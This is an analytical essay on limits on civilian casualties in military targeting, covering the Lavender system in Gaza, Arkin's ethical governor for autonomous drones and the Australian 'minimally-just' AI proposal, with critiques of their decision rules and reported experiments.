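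A limit on each strike also does not cap the total. If Israel had struck all 37,000 men on Lavender's longest list and killed 20 civilians each time, 740,000 civilians would have died, about a third of Gaza's population. The actual toll was far lower, though not because of the limit of 20. Palestinian health authorities had counted more than 45,000 deaths, including fighters, by December 2024. The daily limit did restrict the total, but the military reportedly removed it.

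### Speed, consistency and review

A cut-off helps when officers have to decide quickly. Two officers with the same estimate get the same answer, and neither has to settle a moral question during an operation. Commanders can also tighten the rule across a whole campaign by changing one number. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that cut-offs force the military to discuss, before a campaign begins, how much civilian harm it will accept. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, thought that commanders who rely on air power need such a check because they are too far from the people below.

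Woods also said there was strong evidence that lower limits lead to less civilian harm. This is plausible, but armies may set low limits for campaigns in which civilians are easier to avoid, so a simple comparison between campaigns could exaggerate the effect. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites its own count of 136 strikes in Gaza that each killed at least 15 people. The effect of the looser limit is hard to isolate here too, because it coincided with a far larger bombing campaign in crowded cities.

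David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a limit of zero civilian casualties was stricter than the law and backfired because it gave ISIS more time to commit atrocities. This consequentialist objection could be right, but Deptula didn't estimate how much the limit prolonged the war or how many people died as a result.

Review by senior officers may also add less than it seems to. When Gersten needed to exceed the limit in the war against ISIS, he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for authority to risk 15 civilian lives. Austin told him to do what he thought best "100 times out of 100", so the decision remained with the officer who wanted to strike. The need to ask may still have discouraged weaker requests, if Gersten asked only when his case was strong.

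### Limits as allowances, and estimates that err

Officers may treat a limit on civilian deaths as an allowance, although the law requires them to take precautions even when the expected harm would not be excessive. If the limit is 20, a planner who expects a strike to kill 15 civilians already has permission, and under pressure to find more targets she may not look for a way to reduce the deaths to 5. She would have to find a smaller bomb, a better time or another target if the limit were zero. This would explain Woods's claim that low limits save lives.

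Errors in the estimates make the problem worse. Garlasco said that the US military never checked its predictions against actual deaths, because it had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. When he selected targets in Iraq in 2003, the population figures came from old censuses. The Pentagon replied that it was generally impractical to measure how well a particular estimation tool worked. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed, because predicted and actual harm had differed in cases he knew of.

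Even estimates that are right on average will be too low for many of the strikes that a casualty limit allows. If 90 planned strikes would each kill 24 civilians, and the estimates are 16, 24 and 32 equally often, the average estimate is exactly right. With a limit of 20, only the 30 strikes with an estimate of 16 go ahead. The estimates for those strikes total 480 deaths, but 720 civilians die. Planners who keep adjusting the aimpoint until the estimate is within the limit will add to this bias if they stop whenever the formula happens to give too low a number.

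Lavender's reported errors would add a different kind of mistake, in which the target is not a militant. If the army strikes 100 men on the list and the error rate is 10%, ten of the men are wrongly marked. If each strike is expected to kill ten bystanders, the strikes on those ten men all fall within a limit of 20, but together they kill the ten men and about 100 bystanders, with no military advantage from killing the intended targets.

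An American strike in Mosul in March 2017 shows how far an estimate of civilian casualties can be from the result. A 500-pound-class bomb aimed at two ISIS snipers on the second floor of a building killed more than 100 civilians. The Pentagon concluded that the bomb had set off explosives ISIS had planted there. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know the building was full of people. The investigating officer said the general would have refused if he had known. A cut-off would have prevented the strike only if someone had counted those people first, and the estimation method made no allowance for hidden explosives.

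### Lives, military advantage and the reasonable commander

Lives and military advantage have no common unit, and a fixed limit on civilian casualties was meant to avoid that difficulty. Replacing the limit with a direct comparison brings it back. People often compare things without a common unit, as when a patient accepts a risk of dying to be free of pain, but the patient bears both the risk and the pain. In war, the attacker gains the advantage while civilians are harmed.

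Some comparisons are still easy. Killing 100 civilians to reach one replaceable rifleman is excessive on any reasonable view. If two strikes would gain the same advantage, the one expected to kill fewer civilians is better. Intermediate cases are hard to judge, such as accepting five civilian deaths to take a bridge that would speed up an advance by a day.

A consequentialist might convert the military advantage into lives by estimating how many deaths destroying the bridge would prevent over the rest of the war, but nobody can trace the effect of one bridge with much confidence. The conversion would also change the law, which applies equally to both sides. An aggressor's military advantage counts in favour of an attack under the legal test even when the aggressor's victory would lead to many more deaths than its defeat, while anyone counting lives would have to treat that advantage as a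 harm.

The usual legal test is what a reasonable commander would have decided. In 2000 a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes tribunal proposed that a "reasonable military commander" should determine the relative values of military advantage and civilian harm. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, the tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive casualties.

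This test handles the two strikes much better than a limit of 20 does. No reasonable commander would kill 19 civilians to remove a lookout for a day, and most would accept 21 deaths to stop rockets that would kill 200. The test also covers whether the general in the Mosul case should have learned more before he approved the bomb, which a cut-off leaves out. That is the right question to investigate, though the answer is not obvious because the evidence about what his staff knew conflicts.

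The test is much less helpful for the bridge. The committee doubted that commanders with different doctrines, experience and national histories would always agree in close cases, or that a human rights lawyer would weigh military advantage against civilian harm as an experienced commander does. Using the commander as the standard therefore favours one way of valuing civilian lives. The test can rule out decisions that no reasonable commander would make, but it often leaves several others open, and an officer with two minutes to decide may want more guidance.

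The two rules differ even more for an autonomous weapon. Its software could instantly compare a casualty estimate with the limit of 20, but to apply the other test it would have to predict the judgement of people who disagree with one another. Engineers could combine the rules by having the weapon attack below the limit and refer everything above it to a commander, much as the US rules did. This works only while the weapon has a radio link and somebody has time to answer. If either is missing, the weapon could not attack above the limit, so it would let the 200 people die and still attack the house with the lookout.

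## Arkin's ethical governor

People applied the American and Israeli casualty limits, but Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted a weapon to apply such limits itself, along with the prohibitions in the law of war. In 2006 he proposed the project to the US Army Research Office, which gave him $300,000 over three years. This was far less than any of his earlier Pentagon grants, according to Communications of the ACM, but he was surprised that the Army had not "laughed [him] out of the room". He spent the first year surveying soldiers, roboticists and policymakers, and the other two designing and testing software. The summary of a 117-page report from the early work, quoted in Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), describes these first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

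The best-known result is a prototype that Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) tested on a simulated drone in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe bounds. The ethical governor is a separate module between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out, meant to force "a second opinion" before the drone uses lethal force. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, write that researchers generally credit Arkin's group with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine, though the medical advice program of 2006 seems to have a better claim to being first.

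### How the governor reaches a verdict

The governor considers an attack only while people have authorised lethal force, a military need exists and someone has accepted responsibility. It then works through five steps:

1. It turns sensor data, outside intelligence and mission information into logical assertions, such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility". It recomputes them whenever the control software proposes an action.
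2. It checks whether the drone has identified the target with enough certainty. The drone's perception software supplies a class, such as "combatant", and a measure of certainty, and commanders set the required threshold before the mission.
3. It compares the assertions with every active prohibition. If even one prohibition applies, the drone may not fire.
4. It looks for an active obligation to fire, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". One is enough, but if there is none, the drone may not fire.
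5. It searches for a weapon and a release position that will destroy the target with an acceptable amount of harm. If it finds none, the drone may not fire.

Each prohibition is a short formula. The one that protects cultural sites applies when the drone has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The governor keeps prohibitions from the law of war in long-term memory, which nobody can change without "two-key" permission. It keeps the rules of engagement for a particular mission in short-term memory.

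The fourth step avoids the mistake Scharre imagined in his mountain example, where a programmer turned a legal permission to attack into an order. The drone attacks a lawful target only if the mission's rules also require it. But this protection depends on the rules. If they require attacks on all enemy fighters and the perception software labels a child lookout as one, the obligation to attack applies to her.

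When the governor blocks an attack, it reports which prohibition applied to the drone's planning software and advises the operator. Commanders could therefore learn which strikes a rule had prevented. On MacIntosh's account, legal systems need this information to test their rules. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor sends friendly forces a request to take the target prisoner.

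### The search for the least carnage

The first four steps don't compare outcomes. The fifth estimates what Arkin and colleagues call "carnage", which covers damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops. They say the governor calculates it "in a utilitarian manner", but they don't give a formula or say how to weigh damage to a building against a life. A utilitarian would also count the lives that destroying the target might save. The governor represents that benefit only by a score for military necessity, from 1 to 5.

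To estimate carnage, the governor needs to know how far each weapon's effects reach. Arkin and colleagues gave the drone hypothetical figures, including these for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Radius of harm to fighters | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
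| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12, a 500-pound bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The search starts with the most effective weapon. It goes through the positions from which the drone could release that weapon and destroy the target, discards any that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least carnage. It then consults a second table to decide whether that carnage is acceptable:

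| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

If the carnage is acceptable, the search stops and the drone fires. Otherwise the governor repeats the search with the next most effective weapon. If no weapon gives an acceptable result, it blocks the attack.

### A funeral and a taxi

The simulated drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs along a fixed flight path. It could attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. Its control software proposed an attack on every enemy it identified. Arkin and colleagues chose this behaviour to give the governor something to restrain, but they expected a real drone's control software to have ethical limits of its own. They set military necessity at 2 because the targets were not especially important.

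In the first scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral, much like the one the US military spared in 2006. The governor's assertions include that the soldiers are in the kill zone and close to a cultural landmark. The prohibition on attacks near such landmarks applies, so the governor blocks the attack without estimating carnage.

The prohibition is wider than its source. Arkin and colleagues label it as part of the law of war, but the text they attach to it bans attacks on cultural property itself, including religious buildings and historic monuments. It doesn't mention cemeteries or ban attacks on soldiers who happen to be near protected property. Counting a cemetery as a cultural landmark and forbidding attacks near it are policy choices. Both are defensible, and the second gives the site a margin of safety, but anyone who saw only the label would think that the law required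 them.

In the second, harder scenario, an enemy convoy stands with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the attack as a whole, and the mission's rules require attacks on convoys, so the governor begins its search with the GBU-12. It rejects a release position that would damage the hospital because a prohibition forbids that. It also rejects positions that would damage the apartment building, because the harm would be too great for a target of such limited importance. It then selects a position that spares both buildings but may kill whoever is in the taxi. The table permits low collateral damage at level 2, so the drone bombs the convoy.

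### Rules first, consequences second

The governor thus combines fixed rules with a comparison of outcomes. The rules first decide which attacks the drone may make, and the governor compares the outcomes of only those attacks. A programmer could write the choice for each weapon as follows. Let *C*(*a*) be the carnage that attack *a* would cause, and let *L*(*n*) be the most carnage the table allows at necessity *n*. The governor picks the attack with the lowest *C*(*a*) among those that break no prohibition and satisfy *C*(*a*) ≤ *L*(*n*).

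This is how a deontological constraint should work, and it makes part of the governor's behaviour easy to predict. If the hospital is on the map and the blast estimate is right, the drone won't release a bomb that damages it, whatever the convoy is worth. The apartment building has no such guarantee. If the commander had scored the convoy at 5, the table would have permitted high collateral damage, and the governor could have accepted a position that destroyed the flats. The residents' safety therefore depends on the commander's score, even though a bomb would be as deadly to them as to the people in the hospital.

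A filter like this can also make the outcome worse. Suppose a target scores 5 and the drone has only two ways to destroy it. The first would damage an empty hospital storeroom and kill nobody. The second would miss the hospital but bring down a block of flats with 50 people inside. The governor rejects the first because of the rule about hospitals and selects the second, which the table allows. An act consequentialist would choose the first. Someone who thinks hospitals should be inviolable would almost certainly want the drone to hold fire rather than kill 50 people to keep the rule.

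The governor fires here because its search never compares attacking with doing nothing. Arkin and colleagues list "none" among the possible responses when they describe the general design, but in the published algorithm the drone holds fire only if every weapon fails. Adding "do nothing" as an option would not be enough. Doing nothing causes no carnage, so a search for the least carnage would always select it and the drone would never attack. To decide whether to fire, the governor has to weigh the harm against some value for destroying the target, and the table takes the place of that comparison.

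### The missile that the governor never considers

The order of the search affects who dies in the second scenario. The governor considers a weaker weapon only if the stronger one would do unacceptable harm. The GBU-12's expected harm is acceptable, so the search stops before it reaches the Hellfire. By the paper's figures, the Hellfire endangers civilians only within 20 feet and would probably leave the taxi untouched.

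Is the bomb the better choice? Suppose that it would certainly kill one person in the taxi and that a Hellfire would kill no civilians. Let *V* be the value of destroying the convoy, measured in civilian lives. The bomb destroys the convoy 90% of the time and costs one life, so its expected value is 0.9*V* − 1. The Hellfire's is 0.2*V*. The bomb is better when

0.9*V* − 1 > 0.2*V*, or *V* > 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43.

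The convoy therefore has to be worth more than 1.43 civilian lives. But the drone has four Hellfires. If each hits or misses independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The bomb is then better only if 0.31*V* > 1, so the convoy must be worth more than 3.2 lives. Both thresholds are proportional to the chance that the person in the taxi dies, so if that chance is 50%, they fall to about 0.7 and 1.6.

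The drone could do better still by firing the missiles first and dropping the bomb only if all four fail. This destroys the convoy about 96% of the time, since 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.9 ≈ 0.96, and the expected number of civilian deaths is 0.41. Both figures are better than those for the bomb alone, so the sequence is preferable however much destroying the convoy is worth. The advantage might disappear if the missiles all missed for the same reason, or if the vehicles scattered after the first one landed. But as long as the bomb still had about a 76% chance of success after the missiles failed, the sequence would be at least as effective as the bomb alone.

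This example uses invented figures, in which the bomb's reach is a hundred times the missile's. The real weapons differ far less, and a real drone might have good reasons to save its missiles. But whatever the figures, a search that stops at the first acceptable weapon can miss one that is nearly as effective and much less harmful.

It also conflicts with the principle of double intention, which Arkin and colleagues say guides the search and which they take from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). The older principle of double effect excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend. Walzer thought this too lenient and added that the attacker must try to reduce those deaths, accepting some disadvantage to himself. A smaller chance of destroying a minor convoy is plausibly such a disadvantage, but the governor never evaluates that option. The duty in Article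 57 to choose weapons that limit civilian harm raises the same difficulty. An engineer could repair much of this by having the governor examine every weapon before choosing one. A person would then have to supply either a value for the convoy or a rule such as "use the least harmful weapon that has at least an even chance of success".

### Where the numbers come from

Arkin and colleagues describe the values in their table of permitted harm as "purely hypothetical", which is reasonable for a demonstration. But the table's structure would cause problems whatever values the military used.

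One problem is the sharp cutoffs between categories. Suppose "low" collateral damage means up to two expected deaths and "medium" means three to ten. At level 2, the governor would allow an attack expected to kill two civilians and forbid an otherwise identical one expected to kill three, and at level 3 it would treat three deaths and ten as equally acceptable. Levels 3 and 4 have the same limit, so raising a target from one to the other changes nothing. The top category has no upper limit, so at level 5 the table would allow an attack that killed 500 people just as it would one that killed 20, even though the law requires proportionality however important the target is.

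The table improves on a single casualty cut-off because it permits more harm for more important targets. The lookout whom the enemy would soon replace might score 1, and the rocket crew about to kill 200 people might score 5. But this works only if whoever assigns the scores knows what each target is about to do. In the simulation, one score covered every target in the mission area. A score fixed before take-off would be the same for a convoy carrying rockets to a launch site and for one carrying routine supplies.

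In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), the roboticist Noel Sharkey, Arkin's most persistent critic, distinguished an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is to choose and aim a weapon so that it does as little collateral damage as possible. The hard one is to decide whether to use lethal force at all, given what the attack would gain. Arkin's search deals with the easy problem, if imperfectly, while a person's answers to the hard one are written into his table. This is consistent with Nallur's doubts about governors and proportionality. The philosopher Sparrow calls it highly controversial whether robots will ever be able to make the calculation.

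In an interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin said that a human being assigns the military necessity of a target. This fairly answers the charge that he expects a robot to judge the worth of a military objective. But it also reduces what he can claim for the governor, because the most difficult part of proportionality stays with the commanders whose judgement he hopes to improve on.

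### Assuming that the drone knows its target

The governor's decisions can be no more reliable than the assertions it starts from. Arkin and colleagues call it "a major assumption" of their work that a robot can accurately tell legitimate targets from others and realistically measure its own uncertainty. Dennis and Fisher observe that the simulations follow this assumption and supply the necessary information in advance. The governor never had to work out that the gathering was a funeral or that the vehicles belonged to the enemy. In the real 2006 case, most of the effort went into finding out where the men were and what they were doing.

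Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the order of the steps makes this a fundamental problem. The governor can't apply a rule about civilians until someone has decided who is a civilian, and in a war where fighters wear no uniforms, that decision depends on details of the situation that no existing scheme covers. The governor therefore relies on a judgement that its rules do not contain. Spiegel leaves open whether machines could make that judgement, and points out that in some areas of medicine, such as radiology, they already classify cases better than most experts. Her argument is a strong objection to the idea that the main task is writing down the law of war, but a much weaker objection to autonomous weapons in general.

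Uncertainty about the target causes another problem. Once the drone's certainty reaches the threshold, the published algorithm treats the target as an enemy and does not appear to include the remaining doubt in its estimate of carnage. Suppose the threshold is 90%, the drone is 90% certain that the convoy is an enemy target, and twelve people are travelling in it. If the bomb kills them all, the expected number of civilian deaths in the convoy is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, which is more than the one death in the taxi. The governor would search hundreds of positions to protect the taxi's occupant while leaving the larger risk to the convoy out of its estimate. A programmer could correct this by adding the expected deaths in the convoy to the total, provided that the measure of certainty was reliable.

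Arkin's design also sensibly allows the drone to take steps to raise certainty when it is below the threshold, for instance by looking again from another angle. The Patriot crews had little time for such checks.

Someone must also supply the governor with the fact that an enemy has surrendered. The algorithm has a branch for this case, but it is useless unless the drone can recognise surrender. Sparrow thought this problem had received almost no attention in the published debate. A raised white flag might be visible from the air, but there is no agreed way for a convoy to surrender to a bomber it hasn't noticed.

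### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Arkin did not claim that the prototype was ready for war, or that any robot would behave perfectly. His claim is comparative. Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that future robots may treat civilians better than human soldiers do, even though telling friend from foe in the confusion of battle is hard for anyone. As evidence that soldiers leave room for improvement, he cites a US Army survey in Iraq in which about 10% of soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. He gives several reasons why robots might do better:

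- They don't have to protect themselves, so they can hold fire when they are unsure.
- They may eventually have better sensors than people.
- They feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge.
- They need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into what they already expect.
- They can combine information from many sources faster.
- They could watch the soldiers beside them and report abuses.

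Arkin's reason about self-protection is the strongest, because it follows from the same calculation that applied to the Patriot batteries. If only a robot is at risk, no one dies when it holds fire, so it should fire only when it is nearly certain. The reason is weaker if the enemy is threatening other people. It also applies to any drone, including one whose pilot decides every shot from a base thousands of miles away. It is therefore a good argument for keeping soldiers out of danger, but it does not yet justify letting the machine decide when to fire.

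Scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress interpret events to fit what they already expect, is a real danger. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, after convincing themselves that it was a descending fighter. But a machine can make the same kind of error without stress if its designers build the expectation into it. The Patriot computer's criteria for a missile were so broad that it would have misclassified the Tornado every time it received the same data.

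The simulations show that software can apply a set of prohibitions and a harm limit correctly when it has the facts. They don't show how the governor compares with soldiers, because Arkin and colleagues did not test it against them. A soldier who knew for certain that he was looking at a cemetery, and that his orders forbade attacking one, would also have held fire. Nallur found no experiments on how well robots with Arkin's architecture chose between actions in difficult situations.

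Sharkey replied to Arkin in the same issue of the *Journal of Military Ethics*, in an exchange that Lucas (2021) calls the "Arkin-Sharkey debate". Sharkey doubted that robots could satisfy distinction or proportionality, and he warned that drones had already made legally questionable killings easier. That warning applies however well the governor works, because a weapon that killed fewer civilians in each attack could still lead to more deaths overall if its owners used it far more often.

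Arkin's case has had a better reception than the prototype. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* describes it as by far the most compelling argument that autonomy might bring moral gains. Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), concedes that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics have usually admitted, though he still thinks something is wrong with it. Arkin denies being an advocate of these weapons. In a published debate about banning them, he wrote that he was against all killing, but that the present level of civilian casualties was unacceptable and that scientists had a responsibility to reduce it. He had earlier argued, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, that an outright ban would be premature because robots might eventually cause fewer civilian casualties than soldiers.

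### Narrow missions, overrides and guilt

Replying to several of the objections in the Weng interview, Arkin agreed that nobody could yet capture all of morality or all the laws of war in software. He said designers should therefore write down only the rules relevant to a narrow mission, such as clearing a building or countering snipers. He would restrict these weapons to high-intensity wars between states, where their behaviour is easier to predict than in counter-insurgency.

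This concession removes many of the situations in which a robot would have to tell farmers from fighters, which makes Spiegel's objection much weaker. But it also excludes Afghanistan, where both the funeral and Scharre's encounter with the girl took place, and the war in Iraq after the invasion, where many of the abuses that Arkin wanted to prevent happened. Clearing a building is a narrow task only in that few rules apply. Families may be hiding in the next room, and a robot would have moments to recognise them.

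Arkin also ruled out learning in the field, because he feared that a robot would widen its own definition of a target. He allowed one exception, a component he calls the ethical adaptor, which can only make the robot more cautious. It contains a crude model of guilt. If an attack does more damage than the governor predicted, the robot becomes less likely to use that weapon in similar circumstances, and after enough bad results it stops attacking altogether. This would address Garlasco's complaint that the US military never compared its casualty estimates with the actual deaths. But the adaptor requires somebody to count the dead, and a drone overhead may not be able to see people buried under a building.

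People can also overrule the governor. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, built a prototype "responsibility advisor" and examined the implications of operator overrides. Arkin told *Communications of the ACM* that a negative override stops the robot from firing, while a positive override makes it fire after the governor has blocked an attack. For a positive override, the software first displays the reason for the block, and two people must then approve the attack. A message also goes to military lawyers for later review.

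The prohibitions therefore bind the machine but not its operators. People decide when to break the law and sign for that decision, which avoids MacIntosh's difficulty about a machine that must know when to do so. They can also override a rule that is plainly too wide, for example if a protected hospital turns out to be abandoned. But this weakens the guarantee that the drone will never bomb a hospital, because two people can override it together. Officers who badly wanted to attack the funeral in 2006 could easily have found a second person to sign, though the prospect of explaining themselves to lawyers might have stopped them.

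### From a governor to a score

The military project ended around 2010. Arkin told Weng that his group never meant to field the prototype, only to prove that such an architecture could work, and hoped that others would take up its ideas. He had little indication of whether the Pentagon would. His group later adapted the governor to health care, where a robot monitors a Parkinson's patient and their carer and steps in if, for instance, one of them starts shouting. Dennis and Fisher describe this as a change from a system that can only veto actions to one that acts on its own initiative for ethical reasons.

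Arkin has since returned to weapons, now asking how to measure whether one is fit for use. The *ASIMOV* programme, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts under the programme. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes work that DARPA funded. Two of the co-authors are from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The paper's example is again the convoy between the hospital, the flats and the taxi.

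This time they propose to simulate many variations of the scenario, rather than run it once with fixed facts, and to score how the weapon behaves in each, including how well it senses targets and reasons about context. They would combine these scores with separate ones for the difficulty of the mission and the capability of the weapon. The results would be used as evidence in a diagram that breaks down the claim that the weapon acts ethically into smaller and smaller claims, until testers can check each one directly. This is an advance on the two demonstrations of 2009, because a weapon could now fail the tests.

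The result would be a number, with an optional letter. For each of the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI, 0 means that the proposed use is illegal and 1 means that it meets the minimum a military lawyer would accept. Higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum. It is hard to see what "20% more lawful" would mean without a common unit for civilian harm and military advantage. The 2009 table used hypothetical values and so left the same difficulty unresolved.

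The letters record abilities that the authors consider beyond what the law requires. A weapon earns an A for double intention, so they treat minimising civilian deaths as optional, although Article 57 already requires much of this effort. It earns a D if it can help with what they call the soldier's dilemma, in which every choice leads to a poor outcome. They cite Scharre's book for the idea and give young enemy combatants as an example. Because the D is optional, a weapon that cannot hesitate over a child could still pass.

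## The Australian proposal for a weapon that only refuses

Arkin's governor has to decide both whether an attack is forbidden and how much harm to accept. Two Australian researchers, Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz, proposed a much simpler module that would only look for things a weapon must not hit. Galliott, a former naval officer, worked at the University of New South Wales, and Scholz was chief scientist of a research company that develops autonomous systems for Australia's Department of Defence. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) ask why a missile with an advanced seeker could not recognise a red cross and abort the strike. They call this approach "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI.

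### How the weapon would work

1. People choose the target and send its details to the weapon, as they would for an ordinary guided missile.
2. On its approach, the weapon examines the area that its explosion would affect.
3. Its software looks for a short list of things: protective symbols, the stored locations of sites such as hospitals and schools, signs of surrender (including electronic beacons), and people who are out of the fight, for example because of wounds.
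4. If it finds one that the planners did not expect, the weapon disobeys the order and follows a failsafe instruction. Otherwise it carries on.
5. It records the refusal so that people can review it.

Such a weapon doesn't select its own targets, so it isn't autonomous in the usual sense, although engineers could add the same module to an autonomous weapon. The failsafe also needs to account for where a diverted missile comes down. If a missile turns away from a hospital in a city, there may be no empty ground within reach.

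Galliott and Scholz contrast MinAI with a "maximally-just" machine, or MaxAI, which would work out everything ethically permissible, including what is proportionate. It could also carry out an attack that morality requires even if its engineers had not foreseen the need. They regard Arkin's governor as the most advanced prototype of MaxAI, but it falls well short of that description because people write its obligations and score the importance of its targets.

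Scholz and Galliott think we have a moral duty to build MinAI, whereas building MaxAI would go beyond duty and might even be wrong. A machine that interprets more and settles more conflicts between interests has more chances to make a fatal mistake. In a conference version, *AI in Weapons*, they claim that a MinAI weapon "will never" take action to harm protected people or infrastructure. That claim is too strong, because a weapon that overlooks the red cross on a hospital will hit the hospital, although the same missile would also have hit it without the MinAI module.

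### Why a short list is easier to test

Each rule specifies something for the sensors to detect and one response, so it avoids most of the difficulties Schieman found in turning the law of war into instructions. Testers also know the right answers, so if the software misses none of 3,000 varied pictures of red crosses, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000 under similar conditions. Nobody could test as reliably whether a machine recognises "excessive" harm, because experts disagree about which harm is excessive.

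Real conditions may differ from the test pictures. *Developing a trusted human-AI network for humanitarian benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) discusses the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and several attacks on hospitals in Yemen by the Saudi-led coalition. The hospitals had reported their locations and displayed a red crescent, but the attackers mistook them for military targets. Dust or darkness can hide an emblem, and its colours may not show up on an infrared sensor. Stored locations would probably have helped more in these cases than a camera. The hospitals were already on no-strike lists, but people can overlook these lists when they plan a strike at short notice. A weapon would check its copy every time, though the list would not include a clinic set up the day before.

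Planners may also become less careful if they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes. Suppose they wrongly send 10 missiles in 1,000 towards protected sites, and the module stops eight of them. Two sites are hit instead of ten. If the planners rely on the module and wrongly send 60, it will stop 48 and 12 sites will be hit, more than the ten hit with no module. Galliott and Scholz warn that complex AI could erode operators' moral skills, but they don't apply the warning to their own proposal.

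### The train on the bridge

Most civilians carry no emblem. Galliott and Scholz mention a guided bomb that struck a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing, and suggest that AI in the weapon might prevent such incidents. But their short list includes nothing that would cover a train. A rule against hitting any train would protect the passengers, but it would also protect trains full of ammunition. Telling the two apart, and deciding how many passengers would be too many, would require much of the judgement that MinAI was designed to avoid.

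A MinAI weapon also does not assess whether an attack is worth making. It would bomb the house where 19 unmarked civilians live with a lookout whom the enemy can replace in a day. It would also have attacked Scharre's girl with the goats if someone had chosen her as the target, since she was neither surrendering nor wounded. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI published an essay arguing that autonomous weapons remove the moment in which a person might spare a lawful target, whether from compassion or on a whim. With MinAI, people can still spare a lawful target until they launch the weapon, but after that it stops only for the reasons on its list, which do not include mercy.

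### From a missile to a label on a screen

The best-known product of the proposal is Athena AI, which an Australian company began developing in 2018. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* how a former military lawyer wrote scenarios with difficult decisions, and how workshops of philosophers, lawyers and engineers then produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework for the software. The software recognises protected symbols, non-combatants, and signs of surrender and injury. It warns an operator not to attack but doesn't abort an attack itself, so it is a decision-support system rather than the weapon that Galliott and Scholz described.

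Roberson and colleagues, who include Scholz and the head of Athena AI, Stephen Bornstein, report no error rates. Create Digital, an engineering magazine, says that the software identifies protected objects "at very high probabilities", without giving a figure. A brochure from Athena AI (2023) also offered "accelerated and more robust military decision cycles" and support for artillery and air strikes. Galliott's later work goes beyond listing things to avoid hitting. *Taming the Killer Robot*, by Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt, proposes 11 "positive" principles for designing military AI.

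A warning helps only if the operator acts on it. Researchers at UNSW first tested this with role players who carried protected symbols and weapons in front of a camera on a disabled remote-controlled gun (poster, UNSW 2023). *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues 2026) reports larger experiments they ran in 2024. Cadets watched short films of a stranger approaching a soldier and had to decide whether to shoot. Some films had labels that imitated Athena AI's and were sometimes wrong. The researchers tested 54 cadets, then blurred the films in case the cadets had seen too clearly to need help, and tested 27 more.

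The labels had no significant effect in either round, although the cadets made plenty of mistakes. In one set of clear films, the researchers estimated a 94% chance of a correct decision about a stranger in military clothing with a rifle, but only 32% if he held an oddly shaped camera. The samples were small enough to hide a modest effect, and none of these films tested a red cross. Even so, the results are a reason to doubt that a label protects people as well as a weapon that aborts by itself. (The labels also did no detectable harm when they were wrong, which a weapon acting on the same errors could not promise.)

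### When the enemy paints a red cross

An enemy who knows that a weapon spares red crosses can paint one on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz call this perfidy under Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, but that is true only in some cases. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting him to trust in legal protection with the intention of betraying that trust, as when a fighter pretends to surrender and then shoots. Painting a cross merely to keep missiles away breaks Article 38, which bans improper use of the emblem. The store remains a lawful target either way, but the weapon spares it.

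If an army responded by keeping the rule, hospital staff and its own planners would know exactly what the weapon would do, but so would the enemy. Galliott and Scholz keep the rule for the weapon and leave people to detect fakes. Planners would check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and because the weapon reacts only to *unexpected* emblems, they could still order an attack on a site they knew to be fake. This works if the planners find the fake before launch, but they can also remove a real hospital's protection by wrongly deciding that its emblem is false.

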